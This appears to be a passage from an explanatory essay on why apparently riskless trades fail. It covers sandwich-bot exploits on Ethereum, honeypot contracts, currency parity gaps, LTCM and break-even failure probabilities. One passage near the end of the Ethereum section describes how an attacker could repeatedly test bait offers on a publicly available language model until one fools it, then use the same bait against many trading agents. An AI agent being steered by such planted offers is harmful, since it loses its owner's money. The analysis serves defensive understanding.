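In a *sandwich* trade, a bot detects a customer's pending order and buys first, which raises the price. The customer's purchase raises it further, and the bot sells immediately afterwards. Torpey (2026), in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*, explains that the bot's profit comes from the worse price the customer pays. Customers can limit this loss by setting the worst price they will accept.

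Suppose this customer has set no limit. A bot that spends $100,000 first gets 50,000 tokens. The customer's $20,000 then buys only 4,545 tokens, and the bot sells its own for $115,238, a profit of $15,238. If the bot spends $900,000 instead, the customer gets 196 tokens and the bot's profit rises to $19,804. Spending nine times as much adds only $4,566 to the profit, so the larger trade is worth making only if the money is in no danger.

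### Why the trade seemed riskless

The $900,000 is in danger if something else happens between the bot's purchase and its sale. Ignoring fees, the possibilities include these:

| Between the bot's two trades | Bot gets back | Bot's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The customer buys, as expected | $919,804 | +$19,804 |
| Nothing happens | $900,000 | $0 |
| Somebody else sells 90,000 tokens | $47,368 | −$852,632 |

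In the last row, the other seller trades in 90,000 tokens for the $900,000 that the bot has just put in. Those tokens were worth about $90,000 before the bot's purchase.

To rule out that row, bot operators sent their two trades and the customer's order as a *bundle*. According to the indictment, as quoted in Steptoe's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), the bot's purchase was to go through only if the customer's order came immediately after it and the bot's sale immediately after that. Under those conditions, the bot either makes $19,804 or doesn't trade, which meets the standard definition of an arbitrage.

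Before the bundle entered the record, a *builder* combined it with bundles from other bots into a block and sent the block to a *relay*, which kept the contents hidden. The relay offered the block to a *validator*, a participant chosen at random to propose the next block, and released the contents only after the validator had committed to it. About 90% of validators used MEV-Boost, the software for this process. MEV stands for "maximal extractable value", the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.

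### Eight bait orders

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who both studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prepared for months. They "learned the trading behaviors" of the traders they would target, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. They also became validators.

The indictment describes eight "lure transactions", orders that the brothers proposed so that bots would try to sandwich them. The bots placed orders to buy about $25 million of the same tokens first. When one of the brothers' validators got its turn to propose a block, a flaw in the relay's software let the brothers see and change the block's contents. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own orders with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought. These sales took the bots' money and left them with tokens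 that prosecutors called "effectively worthless".

The defence denied the prosecutors' allegation that the tokens were hard to trade, saying that several exchanges listed them. It also pointed out that the indictment never explained how the bots' purchases could go through when their conditions forbade it. The explanation is probably that the builders and relays enforced the conditions, while Ethereum itself would accept the purchase without the rest of the bundle. The *Post mortem* by Flashbots, which maintained the faulty software, puts the loss at about $20 million and reports that the flaw has been fixed.

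If so, the guarantee depended on the validator, whom the bots' operators had not chosen and had no contract with. The missing risk was that the validator was also trading against the bots. A validator must deposit 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, which was worth a little under $60,000 in April 2023, and can lose some of it for breaking the network's rules. The threat of that loss may deter a validator from cheating over a small sum, but not over $25 million.

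### Was it fraud?

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. They accused the brothers of setting up shell companies, refusing to return the money, and searching online for extradition procedures and the crimes they were charged with.

The defence replied that fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim, and that the brothers had never communicated with the bots' owners. It said the bots lost the money through their own purchases while trying to profit at the expense of less sophisticated users. The press treated the case as a test of "code is law", the idea that anything the software permits is legal. In its memorandum, the defence expressly declined to rely on that idea and accepted that conduct the code allows could still break some other rule.

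After a three-week trial in New York in 2025, the jury could not agree on a verdict and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial. Jurors told her the strain had left some of them in tears, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting. That December, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), a cryptocurrency advocacy group, offered the court a brief supporting acquittal.

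Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, which rules out a retrial. She held that prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the brothers had sent the relay some false data, but this did not change what the relay did. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes Clarke's description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She compared the case to Avraham Eisenberg's 2022 exploit of the cryptocurrency exchange Mango Markets, where the fraud charges had also failed.

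Cryptocurrency lawyers welcomed the rejection of what they called the "honest validator" theory. Peter Van Valkenburgh of the advocacy group Coin Center had feared that the theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. The ruling is narrower than some who celebrated it suggested. Clarke wrote that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral", or even whether it violated "uncharged crimes", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Still, a bot's owner who suffers a similar loss is unlikely to see anyone convicted of wire fraud, at least where nobody has lied.

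### Contracts that seem to pay out by mistake

Bait was already in use before 2023. The defence memorandum cites a 2021 CoinDesk report about a trader who had "poisoned" front-running bots for a profit of $250,000. An older kind of bait is the *honeypot*, a program on Ethereum that seems to contain a coding error anyone can exploit for profit. The victim has to send money to exploit the error, and a second, hidden fault traps the money.

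Torres, Steichen and State (2019), in *The Art of The Scam*, describe a simple one. The code seems to offer its whole balance, plus the sender's own money, to anyone who sends at least as much as the program holds. If it holds 1 ether, a reader expects to send 1 and get back 2. But Ethereum adds the payment to the balance before the code makes its comparison. With an original balance *B* and a payment *v*, the condition is really

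*v* ≥ *B* + *v*,

which is false whenever *B* is above zero. The payment stays in the program, and only the creator can take it out.

Torres and colleagues collected 24 known honeypots, sorted them into eight techniques and built a tool, HoneyBadger, to find more. It uses *symbolic execution*, which follows the paths a program could take with unknowns in place of actual numbers. They then used it to search the contracts, as programs on Ethereum are called, created between August 2015 and October 2018.

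| Stage of the search | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Collected | 2,019,434 |
| Left after removing exact copies | 151,935 |
| Able both to receive and to pay out money | 48,487 |
| Flagged as honeypots | 460 |
| Flagged, with source code available to check | 323 |
| Confirmed by hand | 282 |

The 460 flagged programs corresponded to 690 contracts, counting copies. The 282 confirmed honeypots had caught 240 victims, meaning addresses that paid in more than they got back and did not seem to belong to a creator. The creators made 257 ether, worth $90,118 when they withdrew it, or about $375 per victim. These totals are probably too low, because the tool looked for only eight techniques and the researchers counted losses only where they could read the source code. The researchers did not distinguish human victims from bots.

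Only about 37% of the confirmed honeypots caught anyone. Users had commented on 87 of the confirmed honeypots, mostly to warn others, and only four of those caught a victim after the first comment appeared. Looking for warnings was therefore an easy and useful check, but often there was no time for one to appear. Half of the successful honeypots caught a victim within 16 hours, and the fastest did so in less than eight minutes.

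Some creators also planned for careful victims. One technique used a long run of blank spaces to push the incriminating code off the edge of the page on Etherscan, a website where people read Ethereum contracts. In Torres and colleagues' example, the trap worked only on the real network. A cautious user who first tried the contract on a test network, where the money is worthless, would have received the full payout. An AI agent that relied on such a trial would have become more confident in the contract.

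### The largest sandwich bot

In June 2026 an attacker set a trap for jaredfromsubway.eth, a bot that one report had linked to about 70% of Ethereum's sandwich attacks in the year to October 2025. Torpey, citing the security firm Blockaid, reports that the attacker spent several weeks creating 66 counterfeit tokens, some resembling well-known ones, and sham liquidity pools where the tokens seemed to offer a profit.

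To make these trades, the bot had to give the attacker's programs permission to move some of its tokens. Early trades used up their permission at once, but later ones left some unused. When enough had accumulated, the attacker used it to take about $7.5 million in genuine tokens. A day after Torpey's report, Antipov (2026), in *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку*, put the loss at $15 million.

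The 2023 episode depended on a flaw in the relay's software, which its developers could fix. In Blockaid's account of the 2026 episode, the attacker used no such flaw and needed only to know which trades the bot would accept and what permissions it would give to make them.

### When the other side knows the rule

The tanks at Cushing would have filled up in 2020 whether or not Syed Shah bought oil at one cent, but the brothers placed their bait orders only because the bots would respond to them. In such cases, the chance of a missing risk depends partly on the trader's own behaviour, because a bot that takes every trade it calculates to be profitable gives other people a reason to create such trades.

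A bot's past success is also weaker evidence of safety than its owner might think, even after thousands of profitable sandwiches. An attacker can study those trades on the public blockchain to learn how the bot decides, and can even supply some of the successes, as happened with the early, harmless trades in 2026. This is an extreme form of the danger of trading with someone who knows more.

How much an attacker can gain depends on how much the bot will stake. In the example, an attacker with 90,000 tokens worth $90,000 can sell them for $900,000 after the bot's purchase, a gain of $810,000. If the bot never spends more than $100,000, the same attacker can gain at most $50,000, by selling 50,000 tokens for $100,000. The limit costs the bot $4,566 on a genuine order, but it reduces the loss if the order is bait and may make the bait not worth planting.

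Neither Ethereum bot is known to have used a language model. An agent that uses one may be harder to predict from its past trades, because it can respond differently to similar offers. But if anyone can buy access to the model, an attacker can privately test bait on it until something works. The same bait might then catch many other agents that use the same model and similar instructions.

Calculating the payout would not have exposed the bait, because the attacker had designed the trade to pass that check. Asking who was offering the profit and why would have been more useful. In the example, the customer is willing to pay $20,000 for 196 tokens when the same money would normally buy 16,667. Some real customers are that careless, but an agent about to stake $900,000 should consider that this customer may want the bot to buy.

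## Apparent free money that was real, and who could collect it

For years after the 2008 financial crisis, a few banks and central banks earned steady profits from an apparent arbitrage in the most heavily traded currencies. In the late 1990s, investors could buy some US companies for less than the value of the shares those companies owned in their subsidiaries, and most of these gaps eventually closed. An agent that refused every trade that looked riskless would have missed both opportunities. But few traders could collect the currency profits, and some who were right about the share prices still lost almost everything.

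### Covered interest parity

*Covered interest parity* is the no-arbitrage principle applied to currencies. If a dollar buys *S* units of a foreign currency today, the forward rate should be

*F* = *S* × (1 + *r*foreign) / (1 + *r*dollar),

the formula that gave 8 roubles to the dollar in the Russian example. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen, and one-year loans pay 0% in yen and 1% in dollars. The forward rate should be 100 / 1.01 = 99.01 yen. If dealers offer 98.72 instead, a bank can take three steps:

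1. It borrows $10 million at 1% and changes it into 1 billion yen.
2. It lends the yen for a year at 0%.
3. It signs a forward to sell 1 billion yen in a year at 98.72 to the dollar, which will bring in $10.13 million.

The bank repays $10.1 million and keeps about $30,000, or 0.3%. Traders call this a gap of 30 *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point.

Funds took much the same steps with Russian bonds in 1998, so an obvious suspicion is that somebody might not pay. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan tested this in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (2018) for ten major currencies against the dollar. Until 2007 the gaps were close to zero. Some reached 200 basis points during the crisis, when banks were afraid to lend to one another. The gaps persisted after the crisis, averaging 24 basis points on three-month contracts from 2010 to 2016.

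These measurements used LIBOR and similar rates on unsecured loans between banks, so a gap might have been payment for lending to weaker banks. Du and colleagues found little connection between the gaps and the cost of insuring against the banks' default. The gaps also remained when they replaced the unsecured loans with one-week repos on government bonds. After trading costs, profits averaged 11 to 19 basis points a year in the euro, yen, Swiss franc and Danish krone, and the trade made money 70% to 93% of the time, depending on the currency. The true profits were probably a little lower, because the calculation left out trading costs on three of the four foreign repos.

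The forwards were also safer than the ones Russian banks had sold. Large dealers usually post margin to each other every day, so if one fails, its counterparty already holds collateral for most of what it is owed. The profit remained even though secured loans and daily margin dealt with the two dangers that had ruined the Russian trade.

### Why banks left the money there

The yen trade earned an average of 17 basis points after costs, which on $1 billion is $1.7 million a year. Rules that followed the crisis required large banks outside the United States to hold capital of at least 3% of their total assets, however safe the assets were. A $1 billion trade therefore needs $30 million of capital. If the bank's shareholders expect 10% a year on that capital, the trade has to earn $3 million:

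3% × 10% = 0.3%, or 30 basis points.

This rough calculation comes from Du and colleagues and assumes that the bank has no spare capital. Under its assumptions, a gap of 17 basis points is real, but exploiting it would make the bank's shareholders worse off.

The timing of the gaps is stronger evidence. European banks report this capital ratio as it stands on the last day of each quarter, so a one-week contract appears in the report only if the bank signs it in the quarter's final week. Du and colleagues found that the one-week gap jumped exactly one week before the quarter ended, and the one-month gap jumped one month before. A three-month contract always spans a reporting date, and its gap had no such pattern. Fear of default would probably not cause jumps on exactly those days.

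Capital rules explain why banks did not close the gap. It opened because investors in countries with low interest rates wanted dollar assets without the currency risk, and demand for that hedge in the forward market exceeded supply.

Hedge funds did not have to meet the banks' capital rules. But a fund would have to borrow ten or twenty times its capital to make such a small profit attractive to its clients, and the banks it borrowed from did have to meet those rules.

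The gaps have lasted. In *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, Shin (2026) studied daily gaps between government bonds up to June 2025. Three publicly available measures (an index of US financial conditions, the strength of the dollar and the slope of US bond yields) accounted for about 64% of the gaps' variation over time. Random pricing errors would be unlikely to follow these measures so closely, though Shin doesn't claim that the measures cause the gaps, and warns that a measured gap need not be a riskless profit. In July 2026 the Swiss National Bank published Borner and Sorg's *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve*, which found that parity still failed persistently between the dollar and the Swiss franc, although the distortions around reporting dates had weakened since 2022.

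### Companies worth less than their own shares

In March 2000 the US technology company 3Com sold the public about 5% of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders within the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at about $95, so the Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share were worth about $142, but a 3Com share cost about $82. Investors were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with plenty of cash, at minus $60 a share.

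A trader who wanted to profit regardless of Palm's price had to buy 3Com and short Palm. Only about 5% of Palm's shares were publicly held, so few were available to borrow. Lamont and Thaler's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* uses option prices to estimate the cost of shorting such shares and finds it high enough to remove the profit.

People who already owned Palm shares had no such problem. An investor with 150 Palm shares could sell them for $14,250 and buy 100 3Com shares for $8,200. If 3Com kept to its plan, the investor would have 150 Palm shares again within a year, plus the 3Com shares and $6,050 in cash. Many Palm shareholders evidently didn't do this calculation or didn't trust the plan.

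Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford (2002), in *Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets*, looked for every US case between 1985 and 2000 in which a company's market value was less than the value of its stake in a publicly traded subsidiary, and found 82. In about 30% of them, the link between parent and subsidiary broke before the prices came back into line. Few studies measure how often apparent arbitrages fail.

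The exact figure depends on how one values the rest of the parent. Mitchell and colleagues used two methods:

| Value of the parent's other business, after debts | Cases found | Ended by December 2000 | Ended without converging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 70 | 66 | 18 (27%) |
| Its value in the parent's accounts | 82 | 77 | 27 (35%) |

The 27% failure rate comes from only 66 completed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 39%. Takeovers caused 14 of the 18 failures. In November 1999, for example, Cordant Technologies offered to buy the publicly held shares of its subsidiary Howmet for well above the market price. A trader who had bought Cordant and shorted Howmet lost 25% in a day. In the other four failures, the parent's shares left the stock exchange. Some parents had pledged their subsidiary's shares as security for loans they could not repay, and the lenders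 took the shares.

A trade can make money even if the prices never converge. Howmet's board rejected the offer, another company bid for Cordant, and a trader who held on until March 2000 would have been 35% ahead. Convergence doesn't guarantee a profit either, because it took 236 days on average and as long as 2,796. In roughly a tenth of the cases that converged under the first method, the trader would have done better in riskless securities.

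The 30% also comes from one kind of trade in one country, and many of the cases date from the internet boom. An agent could use it as a rough starting point for a similar pair of shares, but would need other evidence for a prediction-market pair or a currency forward. The figure doesn't measure how often a contract turns out to be void, a counterparty fails or an offer is bait.

Some of the gaps may not have been mispricing. Nabisco, one of the companies in the sample, faced possible tobacco claims that did not appear on its balance sheet and might have justified a low price. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell mispriced companies from fairly priced ones with large hidden debts.

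They also doubt that shorting costs explain the whole gap. One subsidiary's shares cost 40% a year to borrow, but most subsidiaries' shares cost far less. When a parent announced a date for handing over the shares, or a favourable tax ruling, most of the remaining gap vanished within days, even though the shares were no easier to borrow. Uncertainty about whether the handover would happen had apparently kept many traders away.

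### Ruined before the prices converged

Creative Computers sold 20% of its online auction business, Ubid, in December 1998 and promised to give its shareholders the rest. On 9 December its stake in Ubid was worth $28 million more than Creative itself. Mitchell and colleagues calculated the returns for a trader who bought Creative and shorted Ubid that day with the maximum permitted borrowing. The trader would have expected to make about 45% in six months. The table applies their percentage returns to a starting sum of $100,000.

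| Date | Ubid stake minus value of Creative | Return since previous row | Trader's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 1998 | $28m | | $100,000 |
| 18 December | $94m | −26% | $74,000 |
| 21 December | $254m | −84% | $11,840 |
| 22 December | $505m | −91% | $1,066 |
| 23 December | $766m | −63% | $394 |
| 7 June 1999 | Creative hands over the shares | +150% | $986 |

The prices converged and Creative kept its promise, but the trader lost 99%. Each time the gap widened, the trader faced a margin call and had to close part of the position at a loss. By the time the gap began to shrink, the trader had hardly any of the position left.

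A trader could avoid this by borrowing less, but would earn a lower return. Mitchell and colleagues found that the average trade earned barely more than the riskless rate if the trader held enough spare collateral to survive every margin call in the sample. Much of the apparent free money was therefore payment for the risk of having to sell early.

The hedge fund LTCM had this problem on a far larger scale. It mainly made *convergence trades*, in which it bought one asset and shorted a similar, more expensive one, expecting the two prices to meet. It made about 40% in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital to $4.8 billion, but kept its positions about the same size. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, it still had more than $125 billion of assets at the end of August 1998, or about $54 for each dollar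 of remaining capital. A fall of less than 2% in the value of those assets, without matching gains elsewhere, would have eliminated that capital.

LTCM could not easily reduce its positions, because they were so large that selling them pushed prices further against it. Its counterparties were demanding as much collateral as they could get. By 21 September the fund was at risk of defaulting within two days. The 14 firms that took it over put in $3.6 billion and received 90% of the fund, leaving the original owners with 10%. By most accounts these firms later got their money back with a modest profit, so many of the trades probably did converge.

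LTCM's models treated its positions in different countries as largely separate risks, when nearly all of them were bets that gaps would narrow. Even if every gap eventually closed, LTCM was early, but it had also missed the risk these positions shared.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had described the mechanism a year before LTCM's collapse, in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). They pointed out that professional arbitrageurs mostly use other people's money, and that these people judge them by recent results. Suppose a fund starts with *M*₁ and makes a loss *L*. In a simplified version of their model, the money it has left is

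*M*₂ = *M*₁ − *a* × *L*.

If *a* is 1, investors leave their money where it is. If *a* is 3, they withdraw two dollars for every dollar lost.

Suppose a fund spends all of its $100 million on an asset that is certain to be worth $110 million eventually, but the price first falls by 20%. If *a* is 1, investors withdraw nothing, and the fund holds the asset until it earns $10 million. If *a* is 3, investors withdraw $40 million, so the fund must sell half of its position, now worth $80 million, at the low price. The other half recovers to $55 million. The investors end up with $95 million, a 5% loss on an asset that was certain to gain 10% if held.

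The trade is most attractive after the price has fallen, when the fund has the least money to put into it. Arbitrageurs fear this and hold back from the start, so gaps can stay open even when everybody knows they will close. *The risk and return of arbitrage in dual-listed companies*, by de Jong, van Dijk and Rosenthal, reports that the gap reached 40% in some *dual-listed companies*, which are pairs of firms that share their profits in a fixed ratio but have separately traded shares. There was no date on which the two prices had to meet.

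Shleifer and Vishny's argument works less well for currencies, because a one-week trade leaves little time for a gap to widen or for investors to lose patience. The cost of capital is a better explanation.

### The argument against refusing every trade

The no-arbitrage principle holds only because people trade on the exceptions. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) makes a general version of this argument. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would earn anything by investigating. People would then stop investigating, and prices would no longer reflect that information. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough to cover the cost of investigating them.

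Suppose looking for a certain kind of gap costs a trader $200 a day, and such gaps yield $1,000 a day, shared equally among the traders who look. Five traders would break even. A sixth would lose money, but if three of the five gave up, the remaining two would make $300 each and others would have a reason to return.

This is a serious objection to an agent that treats every apparent arbitrage as a trap. Its owner would forgo real profits. If many agents did this, price gaps would widen, and those who use markets for ordinary purposes, such as a Japanese insurer hedging its dollar bonds, would pay more. Software may also be able to read a contract's rules for much less than $200, in which case a careful agent could profit from gaps too small to be worth a person's time.

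But the argument doesn't imply that any particular trader should take the trade. The profits Grossman and Stiglitz describe compensate traders for finding something out. An agent that just sees two prices on a screen and buys has done none of that work, so it has no reason to expect the profit. Even an agent that has done the work may be the sixth trader.

### Who collected

In the yen example, anyone who lent yen and hedged them earned 1.3% in dollars. A bank that borrows dollars at 1% gains 0.3 percentage points, one that borrows at 1.25% gains 0.05, and a retail customer who pays a broker 3% loses 1.7. Rime, Schrimpf and Syrstad (2019), in *Covered Interest Parity Arbitrage*, repeated the calculation using the rates at which banks could raise new money from outside investors. For most banks, parity held fairly well and there was no profit to collect.

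The exceptions were a small group of highly rated global banks. In the years before a 2016 reform of US money market funds, which had been large lenders to banks, these banks could earn an average of up to 14 basis points in yen and Swiss francs. Banks rated slightly lower could earn 1 to 4 basis points. Besides cheap funding, the best profits required an account at the foreign central bank, which only certain institutions may hold. Rime and colleagues also found that when a bank borrowed more to enlarge the trade, its borrowing costs rose and used up much of the profit.

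The 2016 reform made dollars scarcer, and the standard measure of the gap rose to between 80 and 100 basis points. The highly rated banks could collect 30 to 40 of those basis points if they could still borrow, but many could borrow less than before. *Money Market Fund Reform and Arbitrage Capital* (2019) found that foreign banks in the United States responded mainly by cutting their arbitrage positions rather than their lending.

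The Reserve Bank of Australia didn't need to borrow, because it already held foreign currency reserves. It swapped other currencies into yen, bought government securities and collected the gap, with daily margin to protect it in case a counterparty defaulted. By June 2016 more than half of its foreign currency assets were in yen, and it had hedged over 90% of those. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the basis*, its deputy governor, Debelle (2017), argued that these trades helped to keep the gap from widening and made it easier for others to hedge. He added that the bank didn't want everyone to make the same trades, because the extra return would soon disappear.

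Plenty of other investors had the cash to do the same, but many had mandates that ruled it out. A federal law, the Volcker Rule, bars US banks from trading currency forwards and swaps for their own profit.

Debelle could also explain who was paying the Reserve Bank and why competitors had not taken the profit first. Banks and investors wanted dollars, and other arbitrageurs lacked the capital, cheap funding or permission to supply them. The people who bought oil at one cent could not explain why professional traders had left the bargain to them. An agent that finds a price gap can look for the same kind of explanation, then recalculate the profit using its owner's borrowing rate, fees and permissions. An ordinary brokerage customer would usually lose money on a real currency arbitrage once these are included.

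## What the cases share, and why a larger apparent profit is stronger evidence of error

In almost every trade that failed, the trader's arithmetic was right. The loss came from something the calculation did not contain.

| Case | What looked certain | What was missing | Could a trader have found it? | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council swaps, 1991 | The spread between two matched swaps | The councils' power to sign | As a doubt, from the statutes | The banks |
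| Russian bonds, 1998 | A dollar return fixed by a forward | A hedge seller able and allowed to pay | The sellers' weakness, yes; the payment ban, hardly | Foreign banks and funds |
| LTCM, 1998 | Price gaps would close | The gaps could all widen first | Partly | The fund's owners |
| UBS, 2007 | A margin on protected AAA slices | Losses beyond the protection | Partly; UBS's auditors came close | UBS |
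| Options box, 2019 | A fixed debt at expiry | Buyers' right to exercise early | Yes, in the options' terms | Mostly Robinhood |
| Oil at one cent, 2020 | A price floor at zero | Negative prices | Yes, in the exchange's notices | Buyers, then largely their broker |
| Ethereum bots, 2023 | A trade that paid or did not happen | A validator trading against the bots | The reliance on validators, yes; the software flaw, probably not | The bots' owners |
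| Khamenei contracts, 2026 | $1 from one of two bets | Kalshi's rule on deaths | Yes, on the contract's page | Holders of the pair |
| Yen lending after 2008 | A return fixed by a forward | Nothing, for banks with cheap dollars | | Nobody |

Robinhood and Interactive Brokers lost money on trades their customers chose, so a broker that hosts agents has its own reason to check their trades.

The table can't show how often such trades fail, because most of these cases are famous for having failed. It also makes the missing risks look easier to find than they were. An agent needs a way to reason about a trade whose outcome it doesn't know.

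### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote about catastrophes such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, but their formula applies to any calculated risk. It splits the probability of a loss into two parts:

P(loss) = P(loss | sound) × P(sound) + P(loss | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument behind the calculation. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed report leaves a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the second part.

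An apparent arbitrage can't lose money if the calculation behind it is correct, so all of its risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong. If 2% of such calculations are flawed and half of the flawed ones lead to a loss, the chance of loss is 1%.

Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields that make 2% look modest, though none is a rate for trades. Between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would probably be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and audits found errors in around 88% of working spreadsheets.

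The same paper divides an argument into its background theory, the model built from that theory and the calculations. Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 97% and the arithmetic 99%. The chance that at least one is flawed is then about 4.1%. An AI agent that never makes arithmetic mistakes would reduce this only to 3.1%, because the model is the weakest part, as it was in most of the cases above.

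Some researchers state what their models leave out. Gebele and Matthes, who found persistent price gaps in prediction markets, assume that the trader can legally hold every position and keeps it until the market settles, that each venue follows its own rules, and that disputes eventually end. An agent could check each of these assumptions for a missing risk.

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, using an election model that gives the incumbent a one in a billion chance of losing. Somebody who knows nothing else about the election should be much less confident that the incumbent will win, because programmers and political scientists make mistakes more often than one time in a billion. A mistake could equally have made the model underestimate the incumbent's chances of winning. But Alexander argues that a flawed model is weak evidence,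 so confidence should move back towards what one would have believed without it, which is about 50% for a two-candidate race.

The reply also shows a limit of the reasoning. A ticket in a fair lottery with a billion players has a one in a billion chance of winning. Learning that the lottery was rigged would not raise that chance for any particular player, because nobody knows whom the rigging favours. Likewise, a flaw in a trader's model does not always cause a loss. A void swap saved a bank money when interest rates were low, and the mismatch between Kalshi and Polymarket would have doubled the money of anyone who held the opposite pair.

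Adjusting a model's own estimate of risk does not help with an apparent arbitrage, because the calculated chance of loss and the calculated spread of outcomes are both zero. Stuart Armstrong's *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty* considers 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.61%, apparently 20 standard deviations. Armstrong puts the probability of such a fall under a normal distribution at about 10⁻⁵⁰. The correct figure is nearer 10⁻⁸⁹, and both are too small for any reasonable multiplier to make the fall plausible. Armstrong suggests widening the standard deviation instead. A commenter objects that the normal distribution had been visibly wrong for decades, because the index had about 28 daily moves of 4.5 standard deviations or more, where the model would predict one at most.

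A second, independent argument helps. If two checks each have a 2% chance of missing a fault and fail independently, both will miss it only 0.04% of the time. But checks often fail together. Banks, councils and their lawyers all accepted the swaps for years, and both the software and the human checker missed the difference between New York's two weather stations. Two copies of one language model reading the same summary may catch few more faults than one copy would.

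### How small a chance is too large

Suppose a trade gains *r* if it works and loses *L* if a missing risk occurs, which has probability *q*. The expected profit is

(1 − *q*) × *r* − *q* × *L*,

and it is zero when

*q* = *r* / (*r* + *L*).

This value of *q* is the *break-even failure probability*. A trade that gains 1% or loses everything breaks even at 0.01 / 1.01 = 0.99%. If half of the errors at the 2% rate above led to a loss, the failure probability would be 1%, making the trade slightly unprofitable.

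The formula can be applied to figures from the earlier cases, some of them illustrative:

| Trade | Gain if it works | Loss if it fails | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched council swaps over five years | £50,000 | £950,000 | 5.0% |
| Russian bonds and forward, compared with Treasury bills | $1.5m | $10.5m | 12.5% |
| UBS's super seniors, for one year | $50m | $21.7bn | 0.23% |
| A $900,000 sandwich trade | $19,804 | $852,632 | 2.3% |
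| 10,000 Khamenei pairs | $300 | $9,500 | 3.1% |

UBS could not have shown from five years of data that the yearly chance of failure was below 0.23%. In the Khamenei pair, "Yes" cost 6 cents on Kalshi and, in the example, 9 cents on Polymarket. The main difference between the contracts was that only Polymarket would count death in office. If traders priced both contracts sensibly, the 3-cent gap was their estimate of the chance that Khamenei would die before the deadline. The apparent profit then only compensated for that risk, and the pair earned nothing on average.

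The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. The yen trade earned at most 0.3%, so if a counterparty's failure wiped out the whole sum, the trade would break even at a failure probability of about 0.3%. But daily margin meant that a failure would cost the bank only a small part of the sum. If that part is 2%, the break-even probability rises to 0.3 / 2.3, or about 13%.

A good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each trade has a 1% chance of failing, a trader still has a 37% chance of making 100 trades without a failure. It would take about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 1%. Both figures assume that trades fail independently, and LTCM's did not.

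The formula covers only average profit. A trade that is profitable on average can still ruin a trader who stakes too much on it, so traders use separate rules, such as the Kelly criterion, to decide how much to stake.

### Few real gaps among many candidates

The value of *q* depends partly on how common real arbitrages are. Suppose an agent scans 10,000 pairs of contracts, of which 10 have a real, collectable gap. The agent finds 90% of the real gaps and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other pairs.

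| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real gap | 10 | 9 |
| No real gap | 9,990 | about 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 59 |

Only 9 of the 59 flagged gaps are real, or about 15%, although the agent is right about 99.5% of the pairs that have no gap. Bayes's rule gives the same answer:

P(real | flagged) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 15%.

Finding every real gap would raise the figure only to 17%, while cutting false alarms to 0.05% would raise it to 64%. An agent therefore gains more from reading the contracts carefully than from searching more widely.

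A low error rate can also become a high one among the matches an agent wants to trade. Suppose an agent accepts 10,000 matches between contracts and 200 of them are wrong, an error rate of 2%, the upper limit in Gebele and Matthes's test. If 1% of the correct matches and half of the wrong ones show a price gap above 10 cents, then 98 correct matches and 100 wrong ones have large gaps. The error rate among those matches is just over 50%.

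The spread of trading agents may make real gaps rarer. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to fair value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. This held for all three model families in the study, but the simulated traders could observe fair value accurately, which no real trader can do. If competition reduced the real gaps in the example from 10 to 2, only 3.5% of flagged gaps would be real.

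The figure of 10 in 10,000 is invented. The closest measured rate comes from parent-and-subsidiary trades, roughly 30% of which ended without the prices converging. Base rates also differ greatly between markets. Real gaps of 2% to 4% were common among matched prediction contracts, but a 4% gap between two quotes for the same Treasury bill would almost certainly be a data error.

### The best of many estimates

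A trade usually has some true edge, meaning the profit it would earn on average, and the agent estimates that edge with some error. An agent that picks the trade with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose edge it has overestimated.

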